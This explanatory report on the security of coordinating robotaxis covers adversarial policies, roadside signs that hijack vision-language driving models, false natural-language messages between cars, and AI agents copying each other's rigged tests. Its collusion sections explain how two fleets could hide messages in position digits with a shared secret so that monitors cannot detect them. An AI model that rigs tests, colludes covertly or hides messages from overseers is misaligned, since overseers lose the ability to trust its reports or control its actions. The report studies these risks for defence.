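Agreement can't guarantee that the cars have a true picture of the junction, so a car shouldn't enter on agreement alone. The agreed order could reduce waiting, but a car would enter only if it was its turn and its own sensors showed that it could cross safely. If an insider told each of two cars to go first, both might brake, but they shouldn't collide.

The agreed order would still be useful. In *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks*, Varma, Quan and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that exchange their intentions and then commit to going or yielding, without a central coordinator. The cars didn't collide, and whenever their paths conflicted, the last car left the junction sooner than it would have under first-come, first-served.

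*Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2024) combines a shared queue with each car's own sensors. A roadside unit puts approaching cars in the queue, gives each a trust score that starts at zero, and sends each car a list of others to keep clear of. If the car immediately ahead in the queue isn't trusted, the list also includes the one ahead of that, and so on up to a trusted car. This way, a fake car in the queue can't take the place of a real one that the car receiving the list needs to avoid. Each car also keeps clear of any vehicle it detects itself.

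Ahmad and colleagues prove that their method prevents collisions if its assumptions hold, and they tested it in two traffic simulators. The assumptions include a roadside unit that nobody has attacked and attackers who avoid crashing their own cars. Each car must also be able to see the one that will cross just ahead of it, and a parked van could block that view.

A car with a blocked view has to approach slowly enough to use its veto. Suppose a van hides the crossing road until a robotaxi is ten metres from the point where the paths cross. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the robotaxi can stop in time only if it is driving at 26 km/h or less. Slowing down from 50 to 26 km/h and speeding up again, both at 2 m/s², adds about 1.6 seconds to its trip. At 50 km/h its stopping distance is 31 metres, so with a clear view from that far away, it would not need to slow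 down unless it had to use the veto.

A car that stops completely loses more time, about seven seconds at the same rates of braking and acceleration, plus the time it stands still. If agreement failed at one crossing in 20 and the cars then treated the junction as an ordinary four-way stop, the average delay per crossing would be about a third of a second, plus the time spent waiting.

As with the random draw, an insider could win the first turn and then stay put, so the other cars would need a rule for skipping a car that doesn't move within, say, three seconds. Skipping it is safe only if they keep checking that it hasn't started to move.

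The veto also can't stop another car from driving into the robotaxi. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't guarantee its own safety whatever it does, because any of them could hit it. A robotaxi in the junction is in a similar position if a compromised car accelerates towards it from the side.

Some designs give the shared plan more authority. In *CoSafe* (2026), cars send their positions and intentions to a roadside unit and follow the safe paths it returns. This raised one driving program's score by 26% in tests with a message delay of 250 milliseconds, and by 16% with a delay of 500 milliseconds, when the paths were based on older traffic data. The unit can help a car whose software has missed a danger, whereas a veto helps only if the car detects the danger itself. But if an intruder took over the unit, cars that followed its paths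 without checking them could drive into one another. A compromise would let the unit tell a car to slow down or stop, but not to enter a space that the car's sensors show is occupied, although an intruder could still block a junction by telling cars to stop.

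## What new risks come from cars that learn to coordinate or negotiate in ordinary language?

A car's veto over a shared plan protects it only if its own software judges the road correctly. Programmers used to write most of that judgement as explicit rules, such as how much room to leave beside a parked car. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported that industrial systems still generally chose their manoeuvres this way, and that learned alternatives were experimental. By August 2026, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi were developing neural networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

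Waymo told Axios that such networks alone don't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates, but its cars also rely on learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower one for rare and complicated scenes. The slower component is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and can answer in text. Waymo (2026) writes that these models are too slow for real-time control and so only give "hints" to the rest of the system.

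A learned driving policy can cope with situations that no programmer foresaw. But nobody can look up the distance at which it gives way, so testers have to infer that distance from how the car behaves.

Some researchers want to make messages between cars equally flexible. A standard V2X message has fields for speed and position, but none for "the pedestrian on my right may cross, but she is hesitating." *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary language can convey intentions, doubts and reasons, takes less bandwidth than sensor data, and works between cars with different software.

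Messages in ordinary language are also harder to check than numerical ones. A receiver can reject a message that implies a speed of 720 km/h, but it can't use physical limits to check a claim that a pedestrian looks hesitant. An attacker can also write a sentence that tells the receiving software to ignore its instructions, which isn't possible with a number in a speed field. Even an accurate description can mislead, because a van approaching from one car's left may be on another car's right. Gao and colleagues address this by converting each description into an object, a distance, an angle and a level of confidence, adjusting these to the receiver's position, and turning the result back into a sentence.

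### Attacks through behaviour alone

An attacker may be able to mislead a learned policy without sending any message. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed this with simulated humanoid robots that had learned games by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while one trained specifically against this runner won 86% of the time. The trained blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner reacted badly to seeing them.

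When the runner couldn't see the blocker's position, it won 99% of the time, so the blocker's earlier wins depended on what the runner saw, not on getting in the way. Looking strange wasn't enough either, since blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time. Retraining the runner against this blocker fixed the weakness, but repeating the attack produced a new blocker that could beat the retrained runner.

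Traffic differs from these games because both drivers usually want to avoid a crash. The attackers in the games could also practise against the victim for millions of steps, and doing the same against a self-driving car would require a copy of the company's driving software or a good imitation. Still, a similar danger appears in simulated driving. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a self-driving car crashed far more often once a nearby car had learned to attack it. In *D4+* (2025), an automated search that could freely vary how a hostile car accelerates and brakes found manoeuvres that earlier work with fixed patterns had missed.

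An attacker can also exploit a car's caution with a few ordinary objects. Wan and colleagues built a program that places objects in simulated scenes until the car gives up a manoeuvre it should have made. It found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Seven of the flaws could make a car stop permanently. In some demonstrations, cardboard boxes or parked bicycles completely off the road were enough.

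One flaw came from the 0.4-metre safety margin that Apollo added to the edge of each obstacle. Apollo treated the lane as blocked if the remaining space was narrower than the car, which was 2.11 metres wide. If boxes lay just outside both edges of a 2.7-metre lane, the software would calculate 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 metres of free space and stop the car, although it would fit with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side.

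Programmers wrote these planners by hand, so learning didn't create the weakness. But they could find the 0.4 threshold in the code and change it, whereas a learned planner might have a similar threshold that nobody can find by inspecting the planner.

### Do people exploit cautious cars?

People can take advantage of a car's caution without any technical knowledge. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes an argument by Adam Millard-Ball, who treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. Suppose a pedestrian would lose five seconds by waiting, and would give up a million seconds (about 12 days) to avoid being hit. She should wait if the chance that the driver won't stop is more than five in a million. Human drivers are often distracted enough to exceed that chance, but a car that always stops gives her no reason to wait. Millard-Ball foresaw three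 possible results: pedestrians bring city traffic almost to a halt, cities fence them off, or people keep driving themselves so that pedestrians still yield to them.

The evidence from roads is mixed. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo cars for moments when a human driver moved into the lane just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 such cut-ins in front of Waymos and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymos and 9.57 metres for human-driven vehicles, or 7.51 and 9.25 metres when they compared only vehicles driving at similar speeds.

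This doesn't prove that drivers bully Waymos. They may correctly judge that a Waymo will brake smoothly, or the longer distance that Waymos keep may give them more room to cut in. The typical driver who cut in was about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of Waymos, at 9.1% of cut-ins compared with 14.4%.

In a study for the American road safety agency, *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) drove a Cadillac on Maryland motorways, sometimes with signs identifying it as self-driving. When the signs were on, other drivers stared at the car more and took longer to pass it, but there was no significant difference in cut-ins or tailgating. The researchers collected the data in 2019, however, when few of those drivers would have known how a self-driving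 car behaves.

Other road users may learn to take advantage of cars that reliably yield. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it is the Waymo's turn, because she knows it will stop. In laboratory games described in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, people expected AI partners to cooperate as much as human ones but were less willing to cooperate in return. A rival company's driving software could learn the same habit if its training rewards short trips.

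One remedy is a car that doesn't always yield. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested this with 27 people, who each crossed the path of a small automated vehicle 20 times. When a collision was possible, the vehicle chose between full and half speed at random, with probabilities from a mathematical model of the game of chicken. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these conflicts.

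The participants behaved as if a collision were no worse than a three-second delay. This is less surprising because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and a safety operator could stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that people also moved to avoid the discomfort of being so close to a vehicle. A company could hardly defend a robotaxi that deliberately kept some chance of hitting people, but it might let the car creep forward. Waymo's cars already seem to have become less timid, and one passenger told The Wall Street Journal that they get closer to other cars than a human driver would.

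### Roadside text as an instruction

A robotaxi has to read signs, such as a temporary board showing which end of the roadworks has to wait, or a kerbside sign limiting stopping to certain hours. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* gives an example in which a model works out whether parking is allowed in a spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday.

A vision-language model may also follow text that has no authority over it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to make such models choose a particular action. They assume an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or its software but can put a sign in front of its cameras. They also assume the attacker knows the model's task instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand.

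Researchers used signs to attack DriveLM, an experimental driving system in which a model uses six camera images to choose an action such as braking or turning. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the system chose the attacker's intended action in 82% of tests on new images with a sign, and 2% without one. With InternVL, an open model, the figures were 51% with a sign and 33% without. Some signs failed in one colour but worked in another, so a few failed attacks wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

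Printed signs also made a small robot car more likely to drive on when another robot car was in its way. Using GPT-4o, the car chose to drive on in 88% of tests with the sign on the other car and 92.5% with it nearby, compared with 4% without a sign. In one case, the model wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that doing so was safe.

Self-driving cars can't safely ignore all text, because they need to follow some road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a model that obeyed a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT" but drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The paper's defence corrected the second mistake by identifying the sign as relevant and driving on as unsafe.

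None of these tests used a production robotaxi, and GPT-4o is far behind current models. The tested driving systems also let the language model choose the action directly, whereas Waymo describes its model's output as hints. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) proposes a similar separation, in which a simple rule-based check examines every manoeuvre a language-based agent suggests. The check could stop a fake sign from sending a car into oncoming traffic, but it would not block a legal left turn or an unnecessary stop caused by the sign.

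### False messages in ordinary language

SafeCoop, published in October 2025, tested what happens when cars receive false text from other cars. Gao and colleagues simulated 32 difficult traffic scenarios, each with four cars that used a language model to describe the road, share their intentions and choose their actions. The attacks blocked, delayed, repeated or altered messages. In some tests, the attacker also invented extra senders to support the altered messages.

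The defence has three parts, each using a language model. The first looks for harmful or malicious text in a message, the second compares the message with what the receiving car sees, and the third compares it with other cars' messages and the sender's earlier ones. Each part gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the car ignores a sender whose average score is above 2.5.

The driving score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when cars finish their route without collisions or other violations. The F1 score measures how well the defence identified attackers or corrupted connections.

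| Attack | Driving score without defence | With defence | Detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | – | – |
| Changed content | 30.3 | 51.3 | 62% |
| Changed content and invented senders | 35.1 | 52.6 | 67% |
| Delayed or repeated messages | 42.3 | 46.3 | 33% |
| Blocked messages | 39.6 | Not applied | 51% |

Cars that exchanged no messages scored 34.7. Cooperation helped a great deal when the messages were genuine, but cars that relied on altered messages did worse than cars that exchanged none. The defence raised the score of cars receiving altered messages by 69%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. It recovered less than a third of the loss from delayed or repeated messages, which are also hard to detect in fixed formats.

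The defence was also slow, taking 0.98 seconds per check with GPT-4.1, while Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds. The simulator paused until every model had responded, so the driving scores don't reflect this delay. Newer models may be faster and better at detecting lies, but that would need testing on real cars. Even without an attack, the simulated cars averaged 0.51 collisions with other vehicles, so the driving system was already weak.

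Negotiation would also allow claims that no sensor can check. A robotaxi at the narrow passage might tell the others that its passenger is having a heart attack. If the other cars believe such claims, every car has a reason to make them, but if they don't, a passenger who really is having a heart attack has to wait. A city could accept these claims only when the emergency services confirm them, but this would bring back some of the rigidity that ordinary language was supposed to remove.

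Comparing several answers doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied teams of software agents that answer the same question and send their answers to a manager. Malicious agents could change the team's final answer, and in some tests they did so every time. The proposed defence picks the answer closest in meaning to a large enough group of the others. It resisted every attack they tried, but like a vote among cars, it relies on most agents being honest.

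### Fleets that learn to favour their own cars

Cars that learn from rewards might also learn to cooperate at other people's expense, like the two fleets in the earlier example that let each other in and shut out the third. So far, researchers have mainly studied how fleets choose routes, and only in simulation. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, warn that human drivers may have longer trips when many self-driving cars learn their routes at once. Even in very simple cases, the standard learning methods often failed to find the best solution or took a long time to find it.

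*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) compares simulated fleets with different goals. Selfish cars crowded onto the best routes. Malicious cars, rewarded only for making human drivers' trips longer, spread out more evenly, including onto slow routes. This delayed human drivers traveling between some places but not others, and a few groups saved time. A city that looked only at average travel times could therefore miss the harm. *RouteRL* (2025), which presents software for such simulations, lists detecting malicious strategies as an open question.

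Fleets that collude may need to recognise each other, and they could do this with messages that look ordinary. Suppose cars report their positions to the nearest centimetre but can measure them only to within half a metre. The last digit is then useless to honest receivers, so a car could use it as a code. Each digit can carry about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), or 33 bits a second at ten messages a second, and a signal meaning "let me in" needs only one bit.

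Cars could hide messages to each other in the exact positions they report. Regulators could require them to round those positions, but a car could also signal by waiting slightly longer at the stop line. Ordinary language leaves much more room for hidden messages. If a sentence has ten places where either of two words would do, it can carry any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, hidden messages without changing its apparent meaning. A roadside unit could rewrite every sentence in standard words to remove these codes, but it would then be one more shared component to attack.

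These figures show only that hidden messages are possible in theory, not that driving software would learn to use them. Cars could also collude without hidden messages. If a fleet's cars are easy to recognise by their appearance, other cars can learn to treat them differently.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad behavior can also spread among AI agents without any agreement to collude. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents worked on programming problems. Most of the problems came with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

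In one experiment, agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier solutions. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

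The effect depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour would start or spread among vehicles.

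The agents learned to cheat by reading a teammate's solution, not through new training. The solution showed them a method and, if it was labeled "accepted", suggested that the method was allowed. A robotaxi that receives only other cars' positions and speeds gets neither kind of information. But a company might let its cars' language models read a shared log of how other cars handled obstacles. Suppose one car illegally crosses a solid line to pass a parked van, and the back-end records a success because the car arrived on time without a collision. Every car that later meets a parked van could find both the method and apparent approval of it in the log.

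A fixed check that forbids crossing the line would stop the cars from copying this, whatever the log contained. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings arrive before then. A company could similarly have people review unusual manoeuvres before adding them to the log.

The findings apply more directly to software agents that write or test a car's code. If one agent rigged a faulty braking test and others copied the trick, the company could install unsafe software on its whole fleet, believing it had passed every test.

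## What can tests, proofs and standards show about the security of such a system?

A company learns nothing from a braking test that its software agents have rigged. A test that hasn't been rigged can also mislead if nobody has decided what it should show. "The street is secure" is too vague for any test to refute. A testable claim has to specify which parts of the system it covers, what the attacker can do, which harm it rules out and what share of the cars can be compromised with the claim still holding.

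| Part of the claim | For the street | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The junction, the narrow passage, all cars within 300 metres, the roadside unit and their messages | Back-ends, software updates, mobile networks |
| Attacker | One adversary with valid credentials who knows all three companies' software and can send any message from the compromised cars | Anyone who also steers a car, jams the radio or puts up false signs |
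| Harm | A collision, or a wait of more than five minutes at an empty passage | Shorter delays, unfair turns, tracking of passengers |
| Share tolerated | A quarter of the cars present | Two liars among four cars |

The full claim is that false messages from up to a quarter of the cars present can't make an honest car crash or wait more than five minutes at an empty passage. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that any judgement about whether safeguards are adequate depends on such a description of the attacker.

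Writing the claim out can expose problems before anyone runs a test. For example, the claim would be false if it did not limit the attacker to messages, because an attacker who could also steer the compromised car could park it in the passage until it was towed.

The tolerated share also has to refer to the cars at the junction, not to all the cars in the city. If an attacker controls 10% of the city's cars, spread at random, and four cars meet at the junction, the chance that at least two of them are compromised is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 5%. With 1,000 such meetings a day, the attacker would exceed the limit of one car in four about 52 times a day, even though 10% is well below a quarter.

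### What a clean record can show

The simplest evidence for a claim like this is a long period without trouble. If an event has probability *p* in each of *N* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, because (1 − 3/*N*)^*N* is close to e⁻³, or 0.05. So if the event has never happened in *N* trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*N*.

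If one company runs 1,000 cars for 300 days and none of them suffers a certain fault, that gives 300,000 car-days without the fault. If the fault strikes cars independently, the upper bound on its rate is one in 100,000 per car per day. But for a failure that stops the whole fleet at once, each day is only one trial, however many cars are on the road, so 300 days without one gives an upper bound of 1% a day. At that rate, the chance of at least one fleet-wide failure within a year would be 97%.

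Adding cars doesn't help with this. To show with the same confidence that such a failure happens less than once in ten years on average, the company would need to run the system unchanged for 30 years without one. If a software update every 30 days alters the parts that could fail, only the days since the last update clearly count, and the upper bound on the chance of such a failure rises to about 10% a day.

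The calculation also assumes that future days will resemble past ones, but an intruder may discover a weakness on day 301 and use it every day after that. The first 300 days show only that nobody had used it successfully, perhaps because nobody had looked for it. Attackers may also have less reason to target a street with few robotaxis than one where robotaxis carry most of the traffic.

### What simulated attacks measure

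Testers can instead create the attacks themselves. In *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023) described testing at the time as black-box testing, in which testers watch what a vehicle does in a limited set of traffic and cyber security scenarios without examining how it decides. The experts at their workshop warned that situations that are hard for a human driver may be the wrong ones to test, because the situations that are hard for a machine can be very different.

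Simulation allows far more scenarios, including ones with many compromised participants. *A Multi-Agent Security Testbed for the Analysis of Attacks and Defenses* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2024) presents MAST, an early simulation platform for studying attacks on shared perception. MAST replays sensor recordings from a driving simulator. In the main example, a car and four roadside sensors report the objects they detect to a central computer, which combines the reports and sends the result back. Attackers take over two of the roadside sensors, and MAST counts the false objects that appear in the combined picture and the real ones that go missing.

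As in the earlier tests with cars that shared finished lists of objects, inventing an object was generally easier than hiding a real one.

MAST also shows how the set-up of a simulation can make coordination between attackers look misleadingly harmless. Independent attackers created more false objects than coordinated ones, but each independent attacker chose its own set of targets, while the coordinated attackers shared a single set of the same average size. The central computer also did not try to detect lies. Hallyburton and colleagues expect that, once it does, it will filter out false objects from independent attackers more easily than those on which several attackers agree.

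MAST replays recordings, so its cars can't react. If a false object appears in front of a car, the car keeps following its recorded path, and the test can't show whether it would have braked or crashed. A closed-loop simulation solves this by feeding each car's reaction back into the traffic. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, November 2026) presents one with 76 kinds of attack on European V2X messages. One program moves the vehicles and another simulates the radio. When an attacker alters a message, the receiving car's software may request a new speed. If it does, the car changes speed and reports the change in its next message.

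Researchers simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, once without attacks and then ten times with different attacks. In the attack runs, 374 vehicles were attackers. In every run, 150 other vehicles had software that acted on messages. In one case, a stationary car sent a false message that it was driving at 46 metres per second (166 km/h). The car behind it accelerated in response and hit it two seconds later at 24 km/h.

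Another case shows an effect that a replay can't produce. A stationary attacker falsely reported that it was accelerating, so car A behind it began to move and truthfully broadcast its own movement. Car B then moved off too. Misbehaviour detection in car B would have found nothing wrong, because the message car B acted on was true. A false message can therefore affect cars that never received it, which matters when deciding what a security claim covers.

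The collision totals are harder to interpret. There were 66 collisions without an attack and 105 when attackers falsified their speed or related data. With all the attacks combined there were again 66, although seven of those involved a car acting on a false message. Danger can also increase without a rise in collisions. In the combined run, the number of encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 859.

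In the other eight attack runs, collisions ranged from 60 to 76. Small changes can have large effects in traffic, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If collisions occurred independently, two runs with the same underlying risk would typically differ by about 11, the square root of 66 + 66. By that standard, only the speed run's rise of 39 stands out. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario with fixed random settings, so repeating the runs with other settings would show which differences persist.

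The simulation was also far from realistic, with 66 collisions in an hour even without an attack. While a car obeyed a message-based command, the researchers switched off the simulator's check that it was driving slowly enough for the gap ahead. A robotaxi would normally detect a stationary car ahead with its sensors and override the false message. The results therefore show how an attack can spread through cars that rely on messages, but not how often robotaxis would crash.

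New UN rules for automated driving require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). One way to establish credibility is to repeat some simulated tests on a track and check that the cars behave the same way. But even a realistic simulator covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include. A single simulated crash can refute a claim that the cars are secure, but a thousand runs without one don't show how the cars would respond to an attack that nobody included.

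### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can cover every case within a mathematical model instead of a sample. In model checking, a computer searches all the states the model can reach for one that violates a stated requirement. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) uses the example of a robot that moves along a numbered track, at most one position at a time. It must stop at position 2, 3 or 4, but its sensor can be wrong by one position in either direction. If the robot stops as soon as the sensor shows 3 or more, it can't stop at position 1, where the highest possible reading is 2. It also can't pass position 4, where the lowest possible reading is 3. The rule is therefore safe for every pattern of sensor errors the model allows.

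Requirements for the street can be equally precise. Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, such as □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The two main requirements for the junction are then

□ ¬(two cars occupy the same square)

□ (a car arrives → ◇ that car leaves).

The first is a safety property and the second a liveness property. *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (2024) uses temporal logic to calculate the positions and times from which every vehicle can cross while obeying all the rules. If none exist, either the rules contradict one another or the traffic situation already makes a safe crossing impossible. If some exist, a safe crossing is possible, but the cars still need software that finds it and drivers or programs that follow it.

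The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of cars. If each car can be in ten states, *n* cars together can be in 10ⁿ. Kouvaros and Lomuscio wrote in 2013 that good model checkers could handle around 10¹⁵ states and sometimes more, or about 15 such cars. Computers have improved since, but each additional car still multiplies the number of states by ten.

A city would prefer a proof that holds for any number of cars. But checking whether a design is safe no matter how many cars use it is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can give the correct answer for every possible design. A line of simple agents can imitate a computer, with each agent storing one symbol of its memory, so allowing any number of agents amounts to allowing unlimited memory. A program that could always tell whether some number of agents would reach a forbidden state could therefore also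 tell whether any given computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

For restricted designs, the problem can be solved with a cutoff, a number of agents large enough to represent all larger groups. If *M*(*n*) is the system with *n* agents and *φ* is the requirement, then *c* is a cutoff if

*M*(*n*) satisfies *φ* for every *n* exactly when *M*(*c*) satisfies *φ*.

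If a system has a cutoff of *c* agents, checking *c* agents is enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio found a way to calculate cutoffs for a class of systems with identical agents, in which at each step either one agent acts alone or all agents perform the same action. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017) uses cutoffs to detect deadlocks in groups of any size.

A cutoff, the number of participants beyond which adding more cannot change the result, has to come from a proof, because a system that passes a test with a few participants may still fail with more. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which a state becomes reachable only with 16 or more participants, so a test with 15 would never find it. According to the same paper, the cutoff for some systems in which participants broadcast to one another can be far too large for any computer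 to check.

The street doesn't fit the restricted designs well because its robotaxis run software from three companies, people drive some of the other cars, and an insider ignores the rules that the identical agents follow. A model can include an insider as an agent that can send any message, but this adds many states to the model, and the known cutoffs may no longer apply.

### Contracts between companies

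Engineers can reduce the work by dividing a system into parts and giving each part a contract, a promise that it will behave in a certain way as long as stated assumptions hold. Two parts fit together if one guarantees at least what the other assumes. In the earlier example of two companies with mismatched braking limits, comparing their contracts would reveal the mismatch before the cars meet. The companies would have to publish their contracts but not their software.

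Different parts of a system can also need different tools. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) describes earlier work that used one program to check the decisions of vehicles in a platoon and another to check their timing.

*Rules of the Road* shows what such a contract for cars might contain. Each car must always be able to carry out a back-up plan of braking as hard as it can until it stops. It may take an action only if the cars behind it can still carry out theirs afterwards. When two cars' intentions conflict, they compare counters to decide which has priority. The proof that no cars crash requires every car to have accurate information about nearby cars' actions and intentions, and to follow the protocol.

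An attacker would target these requirements. A compromised car could report a false counter to keep taking priority, or announce that it will stay in its lane and then change lanes. The proof would remain correct, but it would no longer apply to that street. A contract meant for security therefore has to specify what a car still guarantees when an assumption fails. For example, a car might guarantee to cross the junction within ten seconds if all messages are true, and to avoid entering an occupied square even if every message is false. The second guarantee still depends on the car's sensors and brakes.

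### Why complete records can miss collusion

Monitoring could catch problems that tests and proofs miss. Because cars already broadcast their messages openly, a city could record all of them and look for signs that two fleets were secretly helping each other. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that some hidden coordination looks exactly like ordinary behaviour, even to an observer who has every message.

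Consider again cars that hide messages in the last digit of their reported positions, which is practically random in honest reports. Suppose the software in two fleets shares a secret list of random digits. To send a hidden digit *m*, a car takes the next secret digit *k* and reports

*c* = (*m* + *k*) mod 10

as the last digit of its position, where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit of the sum. Since *k* is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, so is *c*, whatever the hidden message. The receiving car subtracts *k* and reads the message. To everyone else, the reports look as random as an honest car's. More data or a better detector wouldn't help, because without the secret list there is no difference to find.

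This method needs a secret that the cars share beforehand. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe ways for agents to agree on one through innocent-looking messages. The first relied on a public-key infrastructure, which links participants to published keys. V2X certificates form such an infrastructure, so the system that protects honest cars from outsiders might also help colluding ones. A newer method doesn't need a public-key infrastructure. Nobody has shown that driving software would learn any of this by itself.

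The city could monitor results instead of messages. Suppose the third company's cars should go first in half of their meetings at the narrow passage, but collusion reduces this to 45%. If the city accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation, it needs to observe about 600 meetings for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. This would reveal the harm, but not how the fleets coordinate or whether they do so at all, since the third company's cars may just drive more cautiously.

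Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also recommend setting rules for the environment that limit the harm in advance. If traffic through the passage has to alternate between the two directions, and every car checks this with its own sensors, two colluding fleets gain little from recognising each other there, so the city doesn't have to find their hidden messages. The rule makes traffic somewhat less efficient, because a car may have to wait its turn when letting two cars through from the same side would be quicker.

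### Do standards cover a vehicle, a company or the street?

The main international rule on vehicle cyber security is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), first adopted in 2020. It covers the approval of vehicles and of the manufacturer's cyber security management system. A manufacturer has to show that it has procedures for finding and handling cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and that it applied them to each type of vehicle. The regulation's list of threats includes forged V2X messages and Sybil attacks, so it takes account of false information from nearby vehicles. But each manufacturer assesses the risk to its own vehicles.

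ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard from 2021, has engineers identify what an attacker could damage, rate the risks, choose defences and check them. It doesn't prescribe particular technologies or cover systems outside the vehicle, such as the back-end.

Newer rules deal with automated driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules on 24 June 2026. Under these rules, manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, submit to audits of how they manage safety, monitor their vehicles' performance and have the vehicles record safety-relevant data.

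GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the version of these rules intended for countries such as the United States and China. A manufacturer has to write a safety case, a structured argument that its system can perform the whole task of driving safely, and support it with simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This suits a technology that keeps changing, and it makes it harder for a company to train its cars just to pass a fixed set of tests. But a safety case supports only the claim it was written to defend, so a company could write a convincing one that never considers what happens when two of its rivals' cars deliberately send false information.

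| Rule | What it assesses about the vehicle | What it assesses about the company | What it assesses about the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Protection of each vehicle type | Its cyber security management | Threats to the manufacturer's own vehicles |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Design of the vehicle's electronics | Its engineering process | Nothing directly |
| New UN rules on automated driving | Ability to perform the whole driving task | Its safety management and monitoring | Traffic as the vehicle's surroundings |

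None of these rules makes anybody responsible for showing that three companies' cars are safe together. Mutual recognition of approvals between countries could widen this gap. The Straits Times reports that the new regulation under a 1958 treaty lets a manufacturer sell cars approved in one member country in the others without further controls. The authority that approves a car may not know which rival fleets the car will meet in another country, or what conventions those fleets follow. The version for the United States and China doesn't provide for mutual recognition, so those countries keep more control but companies face more paperwork.

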